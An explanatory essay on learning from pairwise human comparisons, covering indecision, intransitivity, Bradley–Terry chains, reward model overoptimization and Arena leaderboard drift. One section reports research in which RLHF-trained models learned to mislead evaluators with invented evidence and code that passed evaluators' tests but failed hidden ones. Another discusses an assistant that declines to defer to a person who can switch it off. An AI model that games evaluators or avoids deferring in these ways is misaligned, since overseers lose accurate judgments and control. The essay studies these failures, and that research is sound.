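Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure how much indecision matters when all priorities are separable. Each decision had five candidates with five numerical features, and each priority favoured one feature. A learning program chose which pairs to ask about and estimated the judge's weights from her answers. They repeated this for 40 random sets of weights.

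In the first experiment, the judge had to choose even when she was undecided, and the program assumed that her answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the loss from selecting candidates with the estimated weights. The average loss is a percentage of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a percentage of the largest possible difference.

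| How the judge resolves indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate more like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but the average loss was small because the program still usually selected a good candidate. Its rare bad decisions could be much worse. Judges who picked people like themselves did the most damage because their forced answers pushed the weights in a consistent but irrelevant direction.

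In the second experiment, the judge could report indecision. The next table gives the results with both thresholds at 0.4. The forced answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is the best case for forced choice.

| Treatment of indecision | Error in weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reports it and the program uses the report | 0.014 | 0.03% |
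| Judge makes a forced choice | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Program discards the question | 0.34 | 1.8% |

A single "can't decide" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference. Forced choice did better only at the highest thresholds, where the judge was indecisive about most pairs.

Indecision is informative, as an example with two priorities helps explain. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 on candour and trails by 0.5 on encouragement. Without noise, a forced choice of A shows only that the weight on candour is at least 0.5. If the judge can also answer "can't decide", with both thresholds at 0.25, that answer shows that the weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, a range half as wide. Choosing A also shows more than it did before, because it now requires a weight of at least 0.625.

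These results come from simulated judges who report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the button to save effort, and that the benefit may be smaller when the program doesn't choose the questions. The program was also given the five features that mattered. A reward model has to learn such features from text, and Flanigan and Si didn't train any language models.

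### Whether forced comparison is flawed from the start

Benavoli and colleagues go much further, calling the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because developers generally collect preference data by making judges choose. Their main concern is human supervision, which they analyse using a game in which an AI assistant can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then accepts its proposal or switches it off. If the assistant treats its estimate of her preferences as certain and thinks she sometimes chooses wrongly, deferring is never its best option, since her mistakes could only make the result worse. Forced choices make a rational person appear to make such mistakes. If a rational person can instead report that two options are incomparable, no other action is better than deferring to her.

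However, this problem arises only if the assistant is also certain of its estimate. In Benavoli and colleagues' 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, an assistant that used only its best estimate never deferred, but assistants that allowed for uncertainty sometimes did. A developer could therefore address part of the problem by making the assistant allow for uncertainty, without changing how judges answer.

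In their account of forced choice, the judge also has an average weight for each scale. If this average expresses her considered view, A and B are comparable after all, and enough forced answers would show which she thinks is better. The objection to forced choice is stronger if the average is only a habit, because more answers would then measure the habit more precisely without making it a better guide to how the system should behave.

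Letting judges report indecision may not help if the developer then discards the pair, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, discarding undecided answers was worse than forcing the judge to choose.

Recording A and B as incomparable also leaves open what the chatbot should say to the novelist. Benavoli and colleagues model an assistant that takes no action when its options are incomparable, and they expect it to defer to the person more often. A chatbot could likewise defer to the novelist by asking whether she wants criticism or encouragement. Her answer would determine which reply is better for her, even if neither is better for users in general.

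## Ordering cases that are far apart

The novelist's chatbot has only two replies to choose between, but a ranking can also include outcomes that no judge has compared directly. Ranking those outcomes assumes that verdicts on nearby outcomes carry over to distant ones. This assumption can fail when a chain of comparisons is long, when judges miss small differences, when training has changed the policy's replies, or when a judge can't tell a correct reply from a convincing one.

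### Long chains of comparisons

Suppose a company has released five chatbots, from A, the newest, to E, the oldest, and each beats the next 75% of the time, which is odds of three to one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these odds multiply, so A's odds against E are 3⁴, or 81 to one. That is a win rate of 98.8% and a lead of 763 Elo points, although nobody has compared A with E. The table shows how these figures change if every win rate between neighbors is five percentage points lower or higher.

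| Win rate at each link | Predicted win rate of A against E | Elo gap between A and E |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.7% | 589 |
| 75% | 98.8% | 763 |
| 80% | 99.6% | 963 |

The order is safe in all three cases, but the gap varies by hundreds of points. With 100 votes on each link, each link's gap has a standard error of about 40 points. Some of these errors cancel, so the standard error for the whole chain is about 80 points, twice that of one link rather than four times. The 95% interval for the gap is about 606 to 921 points. Four times as many votes would halve its width.

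Errors that push every link in the same direction don't cancel. If one judge in six picks at random and the rest prefer the newer chatbot 80% of the time, the observed win rate at each link is 75%. The estimated gap is then 763 points with the random votes included and 963 without them. More votes from the same mix of judges would only narrow the interval around the lower figure.

*Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) reports that the error in the estimated score difference between two outcomes depends on their *effective resistance*, a quantity from circuit theory. Each compared pair acts like a wire, and more informative votes lower its resistance. Resistances add up along a chain, and a second route between the same two outcomes lowers the total. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) bounds the error for each pair with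 one term for its effective resistance and another for how well connected the whole network is. The bound assumes that the spread of true scores stays within a fixed limit as the network grows. A growing chain in which each outcome is preferred to the next 75% of the time eventually exceeds any such limit.

The company could also compare A with E directly, but E would win only about once in 100 votes, so an estimate from those votes alone would depend heavily on how many times E happened to win.

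| Upsets in 100 votes | Probability | Best-fitting Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | Infinite |
| 1 | 36% | 798 |
| 2 | 22% | 676 |
| 3 or more | 12% | 604 or less |

Adding these 100 votes to the 400 on the links would reduce the standard error only from 80 points to about 72. The company would do better to compare A with E through C. If the model is right, A beats C and C beats E, each 90% of the time, and 200 votes on each pair would give a standard error of 58 points, compared with 79 if all 400 votes were on A against E.

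A direct comparison is more useful for testing the model. If one judge in six picked at random, A would beat E only 91% of the time, which means about nine upsets in 100 votes instead of one. If the predicted 98.8% were correct, five or more upsets in 100 votes would occur less than 1% of the time. A fairly small number of direct votes can therefore show that something is wrong with the chain, though not which link is at fault. To find out what a gap of 763 points means for users, the company needs an outside measure, such as the share of programming tasks each chatbot completes.

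### Differences too small to notice

The chatbots differed enough for judges to prefer one in each pair. Sometimes judges notice no difference between neighbours in a series, yet easily tell the first from the last. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. A drinker who dislikes sugar can't taste the difference one grain makes, so she rates each cup equal to the next, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the final one.

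Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, because people can't detect every difference. In a *semiorder*, each outcome has a value, but the judge prefers one outcome to another only if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Her preferences are then transitive, because two differences that each exceed the threshold add up to one that also does, but her ties need not be, because differences below the threshold can add up to one above it.

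A chain of ties is therefore misleading. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the Bradley–Terry model gives all 1,000 cups the same score and predicts that the first cup beats the last 50% of the time, when in fact it wins every time. A single direct comparison between these two cups corrects the order, whereas for the five chatbots a direct comparison could only confirm it.

Comparisons with a third cup can also reveal a difference that the drinker can't taste directly. Suppose her threshold is 50 grains, so cups 300 and 320 taste the same to her. Cup 360 tastes sweeter than cup 300 but no sweeter than cup 320, so cup 320 must contain more sugar than cup 300. Repeating the comparison of two neighbouring cups helps only if her perception varies slightly from one tasting to the next, as in Thurstone's account. Even then, if she picked the less sweet cup 50.1% of the time, she would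 need about 960,000 tastings to rule out an even split.

### Steps that each look like an improvement

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) combined imperceptible differences with a reward. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He feels no difference between adjacent settings, so each step seems worth taking. At the top he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to zero. Quinn thinks that these preferences are natural although they aren't transitive, and that it can be rational for the man to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

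Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that at least one step must change how the man feels. Suppose he records his discomfort many times at each setting. At setting 10, he might report no discomfort 82% of the time and slight discomfort the other 18%. If every setting produced the same pattern of reports as the next, setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0, which it doesn't. Some step must therefore change the pattern, perhaps to 81% and 19% at setting 11.

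He doesn't need perfect perception for this. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare him to a meter that displays only whole kilovolts. However slowly the voltage rises, at some point the display changes from 0 to 1.

Comparing two neighbouring settings may still miss the change. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's example, the man reports very great pain 49% of the time when he goes straight from 0 to setting 750, and 51% when he goes straight from 0 to 751. When he switches between 750 and 751, he reports it exactly half the time at both. If judges' impressions of a reply similarly depend on the reply beside it, assessing the replies separately could reveal a difference that a side-by-side comparison misses.

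In a version of the puzzle by the philosopher Erik Carlson, the man can feel some of the increases in pain, but at every step the $10,000 seems to outweigh them. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this reasoning to the shortcut that Tversky studied, in which people ignore a feature when two options are similar on it. One judge earlier ignored small differences in length in the same way.

Suppose a developer changes a chatbot's standard reply 120 times, adding one useful detail and a few words each time. Each detail is worth 10, but the burden of reading grows faster than the length, so that after n changes the value of the reply is

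V = 10n − n²/10.

| Changes | 0 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 210 | 250 | 240 | 90 | −240 |

A judge who compares each version with the one before it ignores the few extra words and always prefers the new version, yet the final reply is worse than the original. If preferences are to be transitive, at least one step must have made the reply worse, and here the first such step is the 51st. Because that step lowers the value by only 0.1, studying it more closely is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Later steps lower the value more, and it falls by 490 in total from the 50th change to the 120th. If the judge compared versions 30 changes apart, the difference in length would be too large to ignore. She would prefer version 60 to both version 30 and version 90, and so would end up within 10 points of the best version.

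Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend a similar remedy for the man with the device. He should compare each setting with a distant baseline, such as setting 0, and ask how much money would make staying at the baseline as good as moving. He might value a move to setting 11 at $60,000 and be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749. He should also evaluate the settings in an order that keeps similar ones apart. He needs a more distant baseline for settings close to 0.

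This procedure gives every setting a number, so the resulting order must be transitive, and its consistency is no evidence that it is correct. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest checking it against direct choices between distant settings, and repeating the procedure with setting 1,000 as the baseline. If the results conflict, the man has to decide which of his judgments he trusts more. They also cite Tversky's evidence that people's preferences were transitive when the options were far enough apart. When Tversky told people that their choices formed a cycle, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

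### Spectrum arguments

Larger steps don't always remove the conflict. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin describe series in which everyone can notice the difference between neighbouring outcomes. Carlson reports Rachels's series in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. Outcome A is one year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense again, and so on to Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because the pain lasts 100 times as long and is only slightly less intense. But Rachels judges A to be worse than Z.

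Temkin's series runs from two years of torture to a very long life with a sore hangnail. Arguments of this form are called *spectrum arguments*, and both philosophers conclude from them that "better than" isn't transitive. If they are right, the conflict isn't a mistake that more careful judges would avoid.

One objection is that the series may never reach mild pain. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches a tortoise because he must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100 and mild pain an intensity of 10. If the first reduction is 5 and each later reduction is half the previous one, the intensity never falls below 90. Carlson answers that the reductions can all be the same size. With reductions of 5, the series reaches mild pain in 18 steps. He adds that people can probably distinguish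 only a finite number of intensities. He leaves open whether the repaired argument is sound.

Anyone who thinks that A is worse than Z and that "better than" is transitive has to accept that, for at least one step in the series, slightly milder pain for 100 times as many years is not worse. It is hard to believe that such a slight reduction in pain could matter so much, and nobody can say which step that is.

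Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer a way to soften this reply. Discussing a similar series about populations, they argue that some steps are merely "almost better", a relation that isn't transitive. For pain, suppose there are 25 reasonable ways to weigh intensity against duration. On each, a different one of the 25 steps from A to Z is a large improvement and the other 24 are slight worsenings. Any given step then makes things worse on 24 of the 25 weightings, but Z is better than A on all 25. The pattern resembles the Condorcet paradox, with ways of weighing in place of voters. Philosophers who think "better" is vague can similarly say that one step fails but it is indeterminate which.

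Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues that giving up transitivity has worse consequences than a strange result about pain. He builds series that combine good and bad experiences. Anyone who accepts the reasoning of the spectrum arguments must then either deny that anything is good or conclude that something good is worse than something that isn't good. Nebel considers that conclusion impossible, so he rejects the spectrum arguments.

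The best-known practical argument for transitivity is the *money pump*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a stamp collector. Her preferences among three stamps form a cycle, and she will pay ten cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. Like the company that went back to its first chatbot, she ends up with her original stamp after three exchanges, but with 30 cents less. The example shows that acting on such preferences can cost money, but not that any of her three judgments is false. She could also keep her money by refusing to trade.

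A developer who collected more votes on neighbouring outcomes would only confirm that each step looks better than the last. Comparing the first and last outcomes directly would reveal the conflict, but wouldn't show which verdict to give up. An outside check helps when the neglected feature has measurable effects. The developer of the ever longer reply, for example, could measure how many users finish it. But no measurement can settle how much a pain's intensity counts against its duration.

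### Replies unlike those the judges compared

Meta found that a reward model can quickly become less accurate when training changes the policy's replies. *Overoptimization* occurs when further training raises the scores the reward model gives but makes the replies worse. Researchers often explain it by Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

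Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of this effect. The experiment needed too many verdicts to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This *reference judge* picked the better reply in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of its verdicts, optimised policies against those models, and scored the policies' replies with both the smaller model and the reference judge. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the reference judge's score rose to a peak and then fell.

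To measure how far the policy had moved, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The following curves fitted the reference scores well:

best-of-n sampling: reference score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: reference score = d(α − β ln d).

A higher α means a larger initial gain, and a higher β means the gain fades sooner. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show the shape of the curve for best-of-n sampling.

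| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance d | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With best-of-n sampling, the gain disappears at twice the distance at which it peaks, and with reinforcement learning it disappears at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

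Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Choosing high-scoring replies then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, so true quality would still rise, but only half as much as the score.

True quality falls only if the errors become systematic outside the range of the original comparisons. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons judges made, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the score keeps rising after quality stops improving.

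Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher reference scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its reference score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. A penalty for moving away from the starting model only stopped the policy earlier, and the reference score at any given distance stayed the same. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

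Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How much more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Their reference judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 separate pairs. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the judge's verdicts, and tested best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 replies each.

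The peak reference score grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. However, ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the reference judge's verdicts were noisy. For the larger reward models, trained on verdicts without noise, √(ln M) had a clearer advantage. Extra comparisons therefore almost certainly bring sharply diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain.

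The theory behind the formula treats the quality of replies as independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so at best they can identify the best of 2M draws. The quality of the best draw rises very slowly with the number of draws. If p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a prompt and K is the limit on the policy's divergence from the starting model, Aouad and colleagues prove that

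gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

If every reply is relevant to every prompt and K isn't the limiting factor, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.77σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.16σ. Using 500 times as many comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the 3.77σ ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

The result also suggests how far to let the policy move. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow with ln(pM), since a lower limit wastes information and a higher one risks overoptimization. By this rule, a developer who collects 500 times as many comparisons can raise K by ln 500, or about 6.2. The rule doesn't give the right starting value, because nobody knows p for real prompts.

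Aouad and colleagues did not test human judges or train a policy. Their proof also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs before learning anything about the replies' quality. A developer who collects comparisons in rounds can use earlier verdicts to find better replies to compare next, so the ceiling doesn't apply to her in the same form.

### Fresh comparisons and other remedies

In iterative training, the developer repeats the process with fresh comparisons of the updated policy's replies, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If k rounds of reinforcement learning together cover a distance d, and each round starts a new curve with the same α and β, the final reference score rises by

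β × d × ln k.

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, one round that covers a distance of 10 gives a reference score of 3.1, while four rounds of 2.5 each would give 7.3. Gao and colleagues hadn't tested their assumptions, and they note that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds because it predicts unlimited gains. By this estimate, fresh comparisons don't reduce the loss from random errors, which recur in every round.

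The new comparisons can cover only the replies the policy produces. The medical chatbot that almost never combined questions with firm advice would rarely give judges that combination to compare. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual approach as inefficient because it relies on the policy's randomness for variety. Some newer methods therefore encourage the policy to try replies whose quality is uncertain.

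*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses old comparisons instead. Its method repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons of replies that the current policy is likely to produce. The paper reports significantly better results than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot data, without collecting new verdicts. But if the old policy never produced a certain kind of reply, there are no verdicts on it to reweight.

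A developer can also train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends such ensembles as a practical direction, but calls the reliance on data from other policies a major bottleneck. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from ensembles as partial and notes that strict limits on how far the policy can move often leave some of its potential unused. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, such as always favoring longer answers, and then all give a bad reply a high score without disagreeing.

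None of these remedies shows whether the final policy is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check it with human judgments not used in training, safety tests, and prompts designed to provoke failures. Judges who see replies from the final policy next to replies from an earlier stage of training can notice when the newer ones are worse even though the reward model scores them higher, provided the judges can recognise the better reply.

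### Replies the judge can't assess

Gao and colleagues defined their reference judge as correct. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out a further problem, the difference between what judges choose and what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The judges wanted it to grasp the ball but rewarded whatever looked right to them.

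*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens with language models, using two tasks where the correct result was known. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

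The researchers trained separate models with three different rewards. One came from a general reward model trained on people's comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Another came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments about such passages. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts, so they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests evaluators wrote themselves.

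| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training. They also spent slightly more time on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

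The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and many passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator easily found its error.

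Wen and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models, which are far less capable than today's, and evaluators with little time, so the figures may not hold for current models or for experts. The evaluators also judged one output at a time instead of comparing two. But the general reward model was trained on ordinary pairwise comparisons, so the result still shows that a policy trained on such comparisons can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

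More verdicts of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. After task-specific training, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. If every question were equally hard and evaluators judged independently, a majority of 101 evaluators would be right only about 4% of the time. Adding evaluators averages out random errors, but it makes an error that most of them share look more certain.

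If two outputs disagree, comparing them directly might help the judge, because one can expose a flaw in the other. But if both are programs that pass every test she can think of, her verdict may depend on which is easier to read, and a ranking built from such verdicts orders the programs by how they appear to her.

Outside checks were much more effective. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness during training, the model gave more correct outputs, and its wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. Rewarding correctness requires a known answer or a thorough set of tests. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, while evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones. People also supplied the correct answers about the passages, but they worked in groups of three to five with no time limit. A developer could have a few people check a sample of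 outputs thoroughly and use the results to estimate how often quick verdicts are wrong.

Using a model's internal calculations to detect misleading outputs proved harder. One such method recognises faulty programs almost perfectly when they come from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues trained, even after they tried to improve the method.

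For tasks without a known answer, researchers have proposed giving judges help from other language models. A model might divide a task into parts that a person can check, write extra tests, or point out errors. Two models might also argue for opposite answers. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A model that writes tests with very large inputs could have caught some of the faulty programs, because the evaluators rarely included such inputs in their own tests. Written criticism is less reliable, since a judge who can't assess the original answer may not be able to assess the criticism either.

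## Whether comparisons track improvement over time

Later AI systems may win comparisons against earlier ones without behaving any better. A new chatbot can win because its answers are more accurate, because they look more impressive, or because the judges have changed. Pattison's claim that developers have made progress without an ideal is true only if behaviour has improved, which leaderboards can't establish alone because they mainly record wins. Showing that wins reflect better behaviour requires measuring behaviour independently of those comparisons and checking that a win means the same thing from one year to the next.

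### InstructGPT's wins and its other results

In OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT, judges preferred replies from its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3, an earlier model with 175 billion. In these comparisons, training on people's verdicts therefore helped more than making the model over 100 times larger. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Judges who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

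The wins alone don't show what improved, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to produce replies that such judges would choose. Other tests help show what changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, it invented facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful.

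InstructGPT's 85% win rate did not reflect its weaker results on other measures. It was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity, and it showed no clear improvement on tests of social bias. Its scores also fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

### How Arena ranks changing models

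The best-known record of comparisons over several years comes from Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes its move to its own website. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. In a company announcement, LMArena (2026) reported more than five million monthly users and said that it sells evaluations to AI developers. Arena therefore has a financial interest in the industry it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue from this business at $100 million.

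On the site described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt and receives replies from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the replies, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the researchers filter out conversations that mention a model's name or its developer. They explain that they chose comparisons because a large crowd is unlikely to apply one scoring guide consistently.

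Arena turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. It shows some pairs much more often than others, and uneven sampling can distort a ranking or reverse it. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that Arena would choose that pair. They set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models that the votes can't separate may share a rank. Cycles are a smaller problem, since statistical models that allow for them barely improve predictions of new votes.

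The weighting doesn't correct for changes in what people ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

A retired model's results come only from prompts submitted before it was retired. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task, but only 20% of the time on another. If the site retires D before the second kind becomes common, D's score mostly reflects the first kind, on which it does worse. The error also affects the other models, because their scores depend partly on their results against D. In the simulation, retiring D placed two of the four models too low and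 the other two too high.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Voters' standards can change as well. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They measured how verdicts changed over time for 2,231 pairs of models, including a pair only if both models were fixed versions. These were either dated releases that the developer had said it wouldn't update or models with published weights.

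| Verdict | Average share | Monthly change, whole period (points) | Monthly change, 2024 only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One reply wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, when one reply wins | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters increasingly rejected both replies, but in 2024 those who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often as before. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

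Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple rule. A voter rejects both replies if even the better one falls below her standard, and otherwise votes for the better one. Suppose she values one reply at 6 and the other at 4. If her standard is 5, she votes for the first reply. If her standard rises to 7, she votes "both are bad", although she still thinks the first reply is better.

Several checks suggest that the voters had changed. After Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversations, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts it was 1.30. Voters they could follow for at least a month became 1.90 points harsher each month. New voters started out 1.25 points harsher for each month later they arrived. Chen and colleagues think people judge a chatbot by a standard that rises as AI in general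 improves. Meeting a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, which fits a standard that changes slowly.

It is less certain that the models stayed the same. A developer can change a model's hidden instructions or its limit on reply length without changing the model itself. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by checking whether each model's replies stayed the same length, and only eight of 40 models passed. For pairs of these eight, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.16 points a month, which is less than the main estimate but still a clear increase. Their data also lacked the prompt text, so the questions may have become harder in ways the difficulty labels missed.

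Over the same period, the average score of models on Arena rose by 245 Elo points. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, with a tie counting as half a win. But "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. That share alone would suggest that AI hadn't improved, and following a single unchanged model would suggest that it had got worse.

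### What a stable ranking leaves open

The ranking was less stable in 2023. The share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model fell in the first months, to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 on, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. This fall doesn't show in the trend for the whole period because 92% of the votes date from 2024.

Chen and colleagues point out that the early votes were few and covered a small set of models. The fall may therefore be partly chance, or voters may have become worse at telling those models apart. For 2024, the 95% interval includes changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months. Changes in individual pairs could also cancel out in the average.

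Even a perfectly stable share wouldn't show that the voters were right. "Stronger" means a higher score from Arena votes, so the test measures whether voters at different times agree with the overall result. Voters who always preferred confident replies to accurate ones could agree just as consistently. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved more of a model's answers after it was trained, although barely more were correct. Arena voters with the same weakness could keep ranking the wrong model first for years.

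The scores also omit some of what voters report. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie between two excellent replies.

### Frozen references

A *frozen reference* is an unchanging model version kept in the comparisons so that later results can be compared with earlier ones. Suppose voters reject both a company's chatbot and a frozen reference in 15% of their comparisons in January and 24% in June. If the rejection rate for other fixed pairs rose by 8 points over the same months, only 1 point of the 9-point increase is specific to the company's pair.

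Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 fixed models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the general change from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the models showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average rise by about 86%, to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

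The correction removes any change that affects all models equally, whether voters have become stricter or prompts have become harder. So it can be useful even if Chen and colleagues are wrong about the cause, and its success isn't evidence that the voters changed. It also misses changes that affect models differently. If more people write in Russian, a model with poor Russian will fall in the ratings even though it hasn't changed.

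Chen and colleagues suggest saving prompts together with their replies as a stricter reference, since this keeps the task fixed as well as the models. They also suggest asking voters both which reply is better and whether each reply is acceptable. Answers about acceptability need to be dated, because training data that combines replies people called acceptable in 2023 with replies people called acceptable in 2024 mixes two standards.

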